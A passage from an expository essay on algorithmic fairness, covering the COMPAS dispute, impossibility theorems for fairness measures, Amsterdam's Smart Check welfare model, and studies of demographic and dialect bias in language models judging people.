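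When the association refuses a good tenant, the tenant's complaint concerns the false positive rate. Designers often pair this rate with the *true positive rate*, the share of true cases that the system catches, and call a system fair by "equalised odds" if both rates are equal across groups. Which error matters more may depend on what a flag leads to. Leben (2020), in *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, describes the view that a system that punishes should spread its false positives equally, and a system that helps should equalise the chance of overlooking someone who needs help. Leben also gives the objection that this view would tolerate any inequality in who wrongly escapes punishment, even though the public may suffer for it.

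Scores can be calibrated in both groups and still produce different false discovery rates. Suppose the association flags everyone with a score above 0.5, and the flagged people all score 0.6 in one group and 0.9 in the other. If the scores are accurate, the false discovery rate is 40% in the first group and 10% in the second, although a score means the same thing in both.

An invented parole tool in Leben's paper shows how easily different measures of fairness can give conflicting results. The tool flags half of the white prisoners and half of the Black prisoners as likely to reoffend, and 90% of the flags in each group are correct. But it wrongly flags about 17% of the Black prisoners who would not reoffend, compared with 10% of the white prisoners who would not.

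### The COMPAS dispute

This disagreement became public in May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending, of bias against Black people. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compared defendants' scores with their records over the following two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black people and 23% of white people as higher risk. Among those who reoffended, it had rated 28% of Black people and 48% of white people as low risk.

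Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that its ratings were about equally reliable for both groups. Of those rated higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Other researchers found that the scores were also well calibrated. Both sides described the same results correctly, but ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they reoffended, while Northpointe grouped them by how the tool rated them.

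Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found a large gap in error rates even at a stricter cutoff for "higher risk" than ProPublica's, which some critics thought was too low. Differences in criminal history did not fully explain the gap. Among people with no new offence on record, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

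The gap in false positive rates matters most when a high score brings a harsher penalty. If judges gave high-risk defendants one year more than low-risk ones, then among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants would serve about two and a half months longer on average than white defendants. Chouldechova's formula gives this figure by multiplying the extra year by the difference in false positive rates.

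*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also found that ProPublica's dataset overstated the share of people who reoffended within two years, giving 45.1% instead of 36.2%. The error affected the calculated reliability of a high-risk rating but made little difference to the false positive rates, so it did not overturn ProPublica's main finding.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that the two sides' measures are tied together by arithmetic. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. Let FPR be the false positive rate, TPR the true positive rate, and PPV the share of flags that are right, which is one minus the false discovery rate. The system wrongly flags FPR × (1 − *p*) × *N* people and rightly flags TPR × *p* × *N*. For every right flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones, so:

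FPR × (1 − *p*) × *N* = TPR × *p* × *N* × (1 − PPV) / PPV

Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*) × *N* gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

The association's first table had a base rate of 10%, a true positive rate of 70%, 70 right flags and 90 wrong ones. The identity gives a false positive rate of 0.111 × 1.286 × 0.7, or 10%, which matches the table.

Suppose two groups have different base rates, but the system's flags are equally reliable in both and it catches the same share of true cases in each. Then only the first term on the right differs, so the false positive rates must differ too. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending. With the other terms equal, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

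A designer can choose whether to accept a difference in reliability or in error rates. Keeping the flags equally reliable while lowering the Black false positive rate to the white level would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who did reoffend. Chouldechova suggests it may sometimes be better to let reliability differ, for example by using a different cutoff for each group. Even a small difference in reliability leaves much more room to bring the error rates closer together.

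Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores, which needs no cutoff. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who have the property get the same average score in each group.
- People who lack the property get the same average score in each group.

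A system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

In the core of the proof, let *p* be the share of a group that has the property, *y* the average score of people who have it, and *x* the average score of people who lack it. In a calibrated system, the scores in a group add up to the number of people who have the property, so *p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*. Rearranging gives *x* / (1 − *y*) = *p* / (1 − *p*). If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, the left side is the same, so *p* must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *x* = 0 and *y* = 1.

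Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a system can approximately meet all three conditions only if one of the exceptions approximately holds. The theorem applies to any method of scoring, so replacing the software with a committee would not remove the conflict between the conditions.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam knew of these problems and tried to build a fair system. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation, which caseworkers were then doing by hand. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It gave journalists the model and ran their tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the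 results.

The label, "investigation worthy", came from about 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that staff had assigned it partly on subjective grounds. The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. It was a type of model designed to let staff see how each feature affected a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for investigation.

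A flag did not automatically lead to refusal. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of Smart Check, explains that one employee would check whether the application needed investigation, another would investigate, and a third would make the decision. But investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes, so a flag could be distressing even if the investigation found nothing wrong.

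The first version produced these results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality. The last two rows follow from the others.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Base rate | about 60% | about 47% |
| True positive rate | about 59% | about 44% |

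To find the base rate for non-Dutch applicants, divide 17.68% by 43.88%. The answer, about 40%, is the share who were not investigation worthy, so about 60% were. For Dutch applicants the same division gives about 53%, and a base rate of about 47%. Chouldechova's identity then reproduces both false positive rates:

- Non-Dutch: 1.482 × 0.500 × 0.592 = 0.439
- Dutch: 0.888 × 0.656 × 0.444 = 0.259

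These base rates describe the test cases, not the city's welfare population. More than half of the training cases had the label, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by three of the measures. They were more likely to be flagged, and among applicants who had done nothing to warrant a flag, they were 1.7 times as likely as Dutch applicants to get one. By the false discovery rate, however, the model treated Dutch applicants worse, because a larger share of the flags against them were wrong. A defender of the model could have quoted that figure alone, much as Northpointe did.

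### The city's choice of measure

Amsterdam chose to equalise the *false positive share*, the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the group's size. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and it thought the false discovery rate was more about efficiency than harm to vulnerable groups.

This is a reasonable aim, but the measure makes the gap look smaller than the false positive rate does. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged when the rate was calculated over everyone in each group, and 70% more likely when it was calculated only over those who did not merit investigation. The first calculation includes applicants who did merit investigation, and they made up a larger share of the non-Dutch group. If the city had cut the share of all non-Dutch applicants who were wrongly flagged to 13.70%, the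 same as for Dutch applicants, non-Dutch applicants who did not merit investigation would still have faced a 34% risk of being flagged, compared with 26% for their Dutch counterparts.

A city can also equalise a measure without helping anyone. Amsterdam could have raised the Dutch false positive rate to the non-Dutch level by wrongly flagging about 95 more of every 1,000 Dutch applicants. Philosophers call this *levelling down*. Weerts and colleagues argue that fairness measures are especially prone to Goodhart's law, because a program that has to equalise a number may do so in a way that defeats the purpose of measuring it.

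The theorems about the trade-off between measures rule out equality on all of them at once, but a more accurate model can still narrow several gaps together. Suppose that, with Amsterdam's base rates, a better model caught 80% of true cases in each group and was wrong in only 10% of the cases it flagged in each. The false positive rates would be about 13% and 8%. The gap between them would shrink from 18 percentage points to about 5, and the gap in false discovery rates would disappear. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the trade-off when it says that reducing bias by one definition is mathematically guaranteed to increase it by another. The conflict is sharpest when designers can only adjust thresholds or weights in a model that predicts poorly.

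### Reweighting and the pilot

Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one.

The city responded by reweighting the training data, so that some cases counted for more than others. Suppose a city has 100 Western cases, 40 of them labelled investigation worthy, and 100 non-Western cases, 60 of them labelled investigation worthy. It could multiply the 40 by 1.25 and the 60 by 0.83, so that each counts as 50, and adjust the remaining cases in the opposite direction. Nationality and the label would then be unrelated in the training data, and features correlated with nationality would lose much of their influence on the model. This corrects the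 data if caseworkers had labelled non-Western applicants too harshly, but it trains the model on a false pattern if the difference between the groups was real.

The reweighting worked by the city's measure, giving Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other people, which the city had not examined. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still treat migrant women unfairly, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

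The pilot followed in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The bias was now reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also sent more people for investigation than the city had intended, and was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate.

The investigation-worthy label was much more common in the training data than in real life, which probably made the threshold too low and caused the excess of flags. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversal is harder to explain. The groups may have differed less among new applicants than in the old investigations, so that the reweighting overcorrected. Chance may also have contributed. In an invented example where the model wrongly flags 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, a gap at least that large would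 arise about one time in six even if the model treated the sexes alike. A pilot of this size can therefore establish little about any one group.

Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, told the council in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

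Amsterdam then went back to relying on caseworkers, who were also biased. The city's tests had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and non-Dutch nationals. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) quotes Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, who described the return to caseworkers as also being a decision, with its own biases. He has a point, since the city stopped the model for a fault it knew its caseworkers shared. But the model's 20% advantage in accuracy over caseworkers in the city's internal tests did not appear in the pilot, so there was no such gain to justify the cost of introducing it. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates, which had asked the city to drop the experiment in 2022, had always said that the existing process was discriminatory too.

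### People, coins and rooms

If no system can satisfy every measure of fairness, perhaps some of the measures are mistaken. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) examines eleven measures and argues that only calibration could be necessary for fairness. Hedden describes a plainly fair system and checks which measures it violates.

He imagines that each person is given a coin at random and then assigned at random to room A or room B. Every coin is labelled with its true chance of landing heads. The system uses that chance as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It does not use the room in its prediction, and nobody could predict better.

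In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the share of coins landing heads exactly matches the label in each case, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
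| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| False discovery rate | 25% | 40% |

The system meets only the calibration criterion. It violates statistical parity, and every error rate in the table differs between the rooms, even though their base rates are equal. The differences arise because room A's coins are easy to predict and room B's are close to 50/50. Hedden concludes that unequal error rates do not in themselves make a prediction unfair, although they can be evidence that something else is wrong.

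He also separates the fairness of a prediction from the fairness of what people do with it. Charging drivers to enter a city at rush hour may hurt poorer commuters, but a government can keep the charge and cut their taxes. Similarly, the association could keep an accurate score and offer flagged applicants help with budgeting instead of refusing them.

The example refutes the claim that equal error rates are always necessary, since one counterexample is enough. It applies less well to tenants. Suppose that applicants from one ethnic group mostly have long rental records, while those from another have short ones because landlords used to turn them away. The second group is like room B, with scores bunched near the middle and more mistakes in both directions, except that its members did not get their short records by lottery. Hedden accepts that real groups differ from his rooms in this way,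 and that the features a system uses may reflect injustice.

Eleonora Viganò and colleagues raise a different objection in *People are not coins*, a reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. A coin's label describes that coin, whereas a person's score typically comes from statistics about other people. They argue that this difference matters morally, so a measure that is unnecessary for coins may still be necessary when a system judges someone by a group's record. The objection seems right about how such scores work, but it needs a further argument to show which measure people are entitled to, because a prediction based on others could be unfair in ways that no error rate captures.

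Other philosophers dispute the special place of calibration. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, observes that we do not think a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring must mean unfair bias, and sees no clear reason to judge algorithms differently. By contrast, *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (2026) bases procedural fairness on equal predictive values alone, with separate requirements for a just distribution. If equal predictive values means equally reliable flags, Hedden's system would fail, because a prediction of heads is right 75% of the time in room A and 60% in room B. Anyone who finds his system plainly fair therefore has a reason to doubt this criterion.

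Calibration is also far from sufficient. The earlier model that used only an applicant's type of housing was perfectly calibrated to complaints, yet it led the association to refuse everyone in the denser housing. Sometimes calibration even requires a system to use group membership. Hedden imagines unlabelled coins in two rooms. We know only that the coins in room A land heads 10% of the time on average, and those in room B 30%. The only calibrated scores are then 0.1 for every coin in room A and 0.3 for every coin in room B. Many people would object to a landlord who scored applicants by ethnic group in this way, even if the averages were correct.

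### The balance between two kinds of error

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) defends a version of ProPublica's concern. Equal reliability, the measure Northpointe preferred, helps a judge decide how much to believe a score, but Hellman argues that fairness usually concerns how we act. For example, a jury that is 70% sure a man threw a punch should find against him in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one, because a wrongful conviction is much worse than a wrongful award of damages.

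The legal writer William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Hellman argues that if courts applied this ratio to white defendants and a harsher one to Black defendants, everyone would recognise the treatment as unequal. We should therefore compare the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups. This ratio was about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants in COMPAS, and about 1.1 for non-Dutch applicants and 0.5 for Dutch applicants in Amsterdam's first model. In both systems, errors leaned towards suspicion for the first group and leniency for the second.

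Hellman's comparison with the courts has a weakness, because a court that demands less proof against Black defendants applies two standards, while COMPAS and Smart Check can produce unequal ratios with a single cutoff for everyone. Hedden's coin system also applies one cutoff to everyone, and its ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B. An unequal ratio therefore does not prove that anyone has weighed the groups' interests differently.

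Hellman largely accepts this, and treats an unequal ratio as a reason to suspect unfairness, especially towards a group that has been mistreated before. The data may be biased, or the system may be adding to an earlier injustice. Used this way, the ratio would have led Amsterdam to investigate its first model, although it could not have shown whether the fault lay in the label, the features or the applicants' circumstances.

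Hellman's preferred remedy is greater accuracy. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black ones. A system that knew defendants' race could count housing only where it was informative, and so make fewer mistakes about both groups. Using race to interpret other evidence differs from adding points for being Black, but a defendant might reasonably want proof that the designers had done only the first.

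### Errors in the labels

All these calculations depend on the labels being correct. A "false positive" is anyone the system flagged whose label is negative, even if that label is wrong. If the labels are wrong more often for one group than another, every measure that compares predictions with labels will be wrong too. Statistical parity avoids this problem because it does not use the labels, but for the same reason it cannot show whether a difference between groups is justified.

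The COMPAS data record only new arrests, and Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, they will catch a larger share of Black offenders, and the recorded base rates will differ more than actual reoffending does. Some white defendants counted as false positives would then be people who did reoffend but were not arrested.

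Courts noticed long before machine learning that arrest figures can misrepresent how groups behave. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), Oklahoma defended a law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state pointed out that police arrested more young men for drunk driving. Hellman recounts that Justice William Brennan doubted the figures because officers might arrest a reckless young man but escort a reckless young woman home.

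Modest labelling errors could change how Amsterdam's model appears to treat non-Dutch applicants. Suppose that caseworkers had wrongly labelled one in ten of the non-Dutch applicants they marked "investigation worthy". Suppose also that these mistakes were equally common among flagged and unflagged people, and that the Dutch labels were all correct. Some of the model's apparent successes would then be wrongful flags. The non-Dutch false discovery rate, the one measure by which non-Dutch applicants had seemed better off, would rise from 33% to 40%, about the same as the Dutch rate. Their false positive rate would rise from 44% to 46%.

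Equalising the measured rates could not have revealed this, just as comparing error rates could not expose the flaw in the complaints model, which made no errors by its own labels. The city would have needed an independent check of the labels. For example, it could have removed names and nationalities from a random sample of old files and asked several caseworkers to judge each file separately. If they had often disagreed, the label was unreliable. If they had cleared many non-Dutch applicants whom the original caseworkers had marked, the records were biased before anyone trained a model.

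## How language models judge people

Amsterdam's label was unreliable, but critics could check the model against it. An organisation can now do without a label by using a general language model. This is a program that learns patterns from an enormous body of text, and its developers then adjust it using people's ratings of its answers. The association could give the model an applicant's file and ask whether she would be a good tenant, without choosing a target variable or marking past tenancies as good or bad. The model would apply a standard it had learned in training, which the association could not look up, whereas Delphi's developers could at least publish the judgements they had trained it on.

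The association would also be unable to calculate error rates, because doing so requires labels. Researchers therefore have to test language models indirectly. Most change one detail, such as a name, and compare the answers, much as the journalists did with Rotterdam's model. Others ask the model the same question twice, or ask people the question as well.

### Trusting a described person

Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, studied five OpenAI and Google models using decisions that involve trust, such as how much to lend someone. They used a standard psychological theory that divides trustworthiness into competence, benevolence (goodwill towards others) and integrity (holding to principles that the other person shares).

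The models read descriptions of a senior manager, a friend who wanted a business loan, the founder of a nonprofit organisation, a trip instructor or a babysitter. Each description presented the person as high or low in each of the three qualities and gave their sex, age (20, 40 or 60) and religion (Christian, Jewish or Muslim). This produced 144 versions of each scenario. Every model answered every version 12 times, for a total of 43,200 runs. About 1,000 people answered the same questions, each about one person.

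Models and people both generally trusted competent and honest people more, but the models reacted more strongly. They rated competent managers 3.6 points higher than incompetent ones, whereas people rated them 1.6 points higher. People also tended to form a single overall impression. The correlation between their ratings of a manager's benevolence and integrity was 0.72, compared with 0.13 to 0.57 for the models. The descriptions varied these qualities independently, so in this respect the models followed the descriptions more closely than people did.

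The models' answers also varied with facts that should not have mattered. For the business loan, most models recommended about $5,000 more for a man than for a woman with the same description. Most favoured Jewish applicants over Christian ones, by $2,000 to $14,000 depending on the model. In the donation scenario, being 60 instead of 20 could add up to $1,700. The other three scenarios showed little bias of this kind.

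Lerman and Dover conclude that the models' demographic biases were stronger and more systematic than people's. The evidence for the models' biases is good, but the comparison with people is weaker. Each model answered each scenario 1,728 times, whereas only about 200 people answered it. Even if people's answers varied no more than the models', the estimate of people's bias would be about three times as uncertain, so the study might have missed a human bias of several thousand dollars.

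Some of the five models also rewarded a quality that others penalised. In the Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* (2026), Lerman warns that two systems can look alike and still judge people very differently. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

### Choosing between two candidates

In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, Rozado (2026) asked 20 models to choose between two people, such as two applicants for the same flat. In twelve scenarios the chosen person received something good, such as a tenancy, a mortgage or a promotion, and in another twelve something bad, such as eviction or deportation. Each pair of documents, one about a man and one about a woman, appeared twice, with the names and gender labels swapped the second time.

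In the favourable scenarios, the models chose the woman in 56.4% of 23,983 decisions. A model that ignored gender would have picked the same document both times, once under a woman's name and once under a man's, so it would have chosen women exactly half the time. The extra 6.4 percentage points mean that, on balance, the label decided about 13 of every 100 pairs in the woman's favour. Removing the gender field but keeping the names reduced the women's share to 54.1%. In the unfavourable scenarios, the models chose men 51.3% of the time, close to half.

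When Rozado varied ethnicity instead, most models showed no significant difference. Across all the models, white candidates did very slightly worse in the favourable scenarios, but this disappeared when Rozado removed the ethnicity field.

Rozado's gender result is the opposite of Lerman and Dover's result for loans, even though Rozado's scenarios included mortgages and business funding. The two studies used different models and questions. Rozado cites an earlier experiment in which models favoured women when they compared two résumés, but came close to parity when they assessed each résumé alone. However, Knowledge at Wharton describes a study by Prasanna Tambe and colleagues in which 11 models rated job applicants, and women and minority applicants scored slightly higher than white men. The gaps were often a few percentage points, and they persisted when the researchers changed the prompts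 or left out the interview transcripts.

The order of the candidates mattered about as much as their gender. In the favourable scenarios, the models chose whoever came first 57.2% of the time. If the association listed its applicants alphabetically, Ms Adams would have an advantage over Ms Young that neither could know about. Order bias is easier to correct than gender bias. The association can ask the model about each pair in both orders. If the model picks a different winner each time, the association can treat the pair as a tie and let a member of staff decide.

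### Names, dialect and grammar

The way an applicant writes can suggest her ethnicity, as language skills did in Rotterdam. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested how language models react to African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises their finding that the models expressed fairly positive stereotypes about African Americans when a text mentioned race, but negative ones when only the dialect suggested it. The gap was especially wide in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. That training may have changed what the models said about race but not how they reacted to dialect.

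OpenAI has long since replaced both models, but newer models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports a test of 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. All 19 rated texts in African American English as less professional in tone and their writers as less educated. All 19 also rated the writers as less employable, and the difference was statistically significant in 14 models. Sixteen rated the writers as less intelligent, and that difference was statistically significant in 11.

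The largest gap was in professional tone. A defender could say that the models were only describing how closely a text follows the conventions of business English. That defence does not work for intelligence, because a person's dialect is no reason to doubt their intelligence.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that the bias grows when a model is given two texts together, which is how the association would compare applicants' letters. It also cautions that the experiments measured which stereotypes a model associates with a text, and that nobody has yet traced the effect to a final decision. Still, these results help explain why some studies find that models favour minorities and others find the reverse. Tambe and Rozado signalled ethnicity mainly through names and labels, but an applicant who writes her own covering letter may also reveal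 her background through her grammar.

Small grammatical changes can change a language model's moral judgement. In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) took 550 sentences about what someone deserves, such as a raise for working hard. They wrote 27 versions of each, changing only the pronoun, the number of people or their gender, and asked nine models to classify all 14,850 versions as fair or unfair.

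Every model called claims about women fair more often than the same claims about men, by 2 to 14 percentage points. Most favoured non-binary people over men by a wider margin. The gap between non-binary people and men was about 10 points in GPT-4o Mini and 30 in one of Meta's smaller Llama models. The models called claims addressed to "you" fair less often than claims about a third person.

Some of the gender gap may come from how the researchers marked gender. Many versions added a phrase such as "as a man", and "I, as a man, deserve a raise" can sound as if the speaker thinks being a man is part of why he deserves it. A person might also find that claim less fair. Even the best model, Grok 4 Fast, agreed with the original labels only 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the nine models were small or already dated when the study appeared.

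### Prestige and misfortune

Court cases allow a closer comparison with human bias, because psychologists have measured how irrelevant facts affect people's verdicts. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) adapted several of their experiments for five models, including versions of ChatGPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three tested for the *halo effect*, in which one impressive fact about someone influences unrelated judgements about them.

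| What changed in the case | Effect on people | Effect on the models |
|---|---|---|
| The employer that discriminated was a prestigious firm, not an ordinary one | 3 times the damages | 1.6 to 3 times the damages |
| The thief was a doctor, not a receptionist | 8 months longer in prison | From 3 months less to 13 months more |
| The expert witness came from Ohio State, not Yale | Death sentence 1.5 points likelier on a 10-point scale | 0.1 to 0.6 points likelier |

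The models were mostly less influenced by prestige than people were. But Liu counts every difference as bias, and some may be justified. The embezzler in the second case stole from patients, and a court could reasonably punish a doctor more for abusing their trust. The experiment can show that the doctor's job affected the sentence, but it can't show that the job should have been irrelevant without an agreed standard for what the sentence should be.

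In another test, the models rated the character of Lucia, a student who lends a classmate her iPad. All five models rated Lucia a better person if the classmate then broke it, by 0.5 to 1.9 points on a nine-point scale. People raised her rating by 0.5. Bad luck raised her moral rating, which is the reverse of the problem of the tenant with old floorboards. A model that reads applicants' letters might similarly prefer an applicant who mentions being burgled.

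Liu averaged only ten answers per version, and they varied widely. Gemini's awards in the discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million. Claude refused to answer several questions. The human figures come from earlier studies with different cases, so the comparison is only approximate.

### Ranking people who need help

Most of these experiments use invented people, but *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) used real records from St. Louis, where homeless households answer a questionnaire and the city ranks them by a vulnerability score. To keep the records confidential, the researchers ran two small models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, on their own computers. They showed each model about 40% of all possible pairs of households, asked which household in each pair should get scarce longer-term housing, and combined the choices into a ranking. Then they repeated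 the process.

If a model applied a consistent standard, the two rankings should be similar. The table gives the correlation between them, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Group | Households | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 698 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

A family near the top of one list could therefore be far down the next, although nothing in its file had changed. The rankings also had little relation to the official scores, with correlations between −0.20 and 0.22. This mismatch is less damaging than it looks because the prompt did not tell the models to put the most vulnerable households first, as the official system does. It mentioned need and available resources but left the ranking principle open.

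The official scores were also a weak benchmark. For single adults, they predicted who received intensive housing help with an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.62 for Llama. For families and young people, no ranking did much better than chance. The researchers did not test how closely two caseworkers would agree on the same households, so the experiment cannot show whether the models were less consistent than the staff they might replace.

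In a separate test, Pokharel and colleagues gave eight models, most of them larger, ten pairs of households that members of the public had already compared. Some people favoured the household more likely to become homeless again, and others favoured the one more likely to stay housed. The models were split in much the same way. When they saw only the predicted risks, every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to favour the household with the better prospects.

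Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, found a similar tendency in 20 newer models. Each model allocated tasks to recipients who produced different returns, so it had to choose between a larger total return and a more equal distribution. Most models favoured the larger total, although common persuasion techniques easily changed their allocations. Describing people by their return on investment may itself encourage a model to maximise returns. An association that wants to house people private landlords reject should still state that aim in the prompt, because a model may otherwise prefer the applicants who need the flat least.

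A ranking can also be inconsistent within a single run. Suppose a model prefers Ann to Ben, Ben to Cara, and Cara to Ann. No ranking can respect all three choices, so whoever comes first owes her place to the formula that combines them. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measure how often this happens with a coefficient from 1940:

ζ = 1 − (number of circular triples) / (largest possible number)

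Five applicants form ten triples, and at most five of these can be circular, so one circular triple gives a ζ of 0.8. A judge who tossed a coin for every pair would make about a quarter of all triples circular, which would bring ζ close to 0 in a large group.

The researchers compared three small models on the St. Louis records and on emergency patients. Llama produced the fewest circles on all four sets of data, while Qwen 2.5 7B produced the most stable rankings from one run to the next. A model can produce stable rankings and still have many circles because it may repeat the same contradictory choices every time. The researchers suggest first comparing every pair in a sample of about 30 cases, which takes 435 questions. If there are many circles, asking about more pairs will not help. Neither counting circles nor comparing runs can detect a model that is biased in a perfectly consistent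 way.

All the models in these rankings had about 7 or 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and were far weaker than today's leading systems. The low correlations are good evidence against using those models to allocate housing, but much weaker evidence about current models, which nobody seems to have tested on the same records.

### Who is asking

A model's moral judgement can also depend on who is asking. For *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026), Fourie, Ray and Manicom held 12,000 short conversations with GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In each, the user described ordinary work in one of 20 professions without expressing a moral opinion, then asked how wrong an act was on a scale from 0 to 100.

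Killing scored near the top of the scale in almost every profession. But average ratings for breaking the law varied between professions by 36 points for GPT-4.1 Mini and 22 for Gemini. Debt collectors and repossession agents tended to get harsher answers than community organisers.

In a tenancy dispute, for example, the association's arrears team and a tenants' adviser might each describe their work and then ask the same model about the withheld rent. The model might judge the tenant more severely when answering the arrears team, and each side would probably take its answer for an independent opinion. Both models tested were small versions that did not reason before answering, and the experiment did not test whether reasoning reduces the effect.

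### Exchange rates between lives

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued lives in Pakistan above those in China, and those in China above those in the United States. GPT-4o might deny having any such preference if asked directly.

The researchers inferred these rates from many small choices. They showed the model two outcomes, each involving some number of people from some country, and asked which it preferred. It could answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders and recorded how often each outcome won. A statistical model then gave every outcome a *utility*, a number chosen so that outcomes with higher utilities win more often. For each country, they fitted a curve relating utility *U* to the number of people *N*:

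*U* = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

Here *a* measures how much the number of people matters, and *b* how much the model favours the country whatever the number. The exchange rate is the ratio of American to Japanese lives at which the two utilities are equal. If *a* is the same for both countries, this is:

American lives per Japanese life = e^((*b* for Japan − *b* for the US) / *a*)

The rate depends on the difference in *b* divided by *a*. If the difference is 2.3 and *a* is 1, the rate is about 10 to 1. If *a* falls to 0.5 because the number of people saved affects the model's choices less, the same preference for Japan produces a rate of about 100 to 1. A high rate can therefore mean that the model strongly favours one country, or that it hardly distinguishes between saving ten people and saving a hundred. The second would be a serious fault, but it is different from valuing Americans less.

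Another problem is that the forced choice makes a model pick one outcome even when it considers both equally good. If it breaks most ties in Japan's favour, it will appear to have a strong preference, because the method measures how often an outcome wins, not how much it matters. When Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, let GPT-4o say that it was indifferent, it valued the lives equally and the hierarchy of nationalities did not reappear. They also found that reversing the order of the answer options in an opinion survey could change models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

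The question's wording may also contribute. It asked which "implied state of the world" the model preferred, so the model may have treated each outcome as evidence about wider conditions. If doctors saved ten people in a poor country, for example, that might suggest its hospitals are improving. The model could prefer that outcome for this reason without valuing those lives more.

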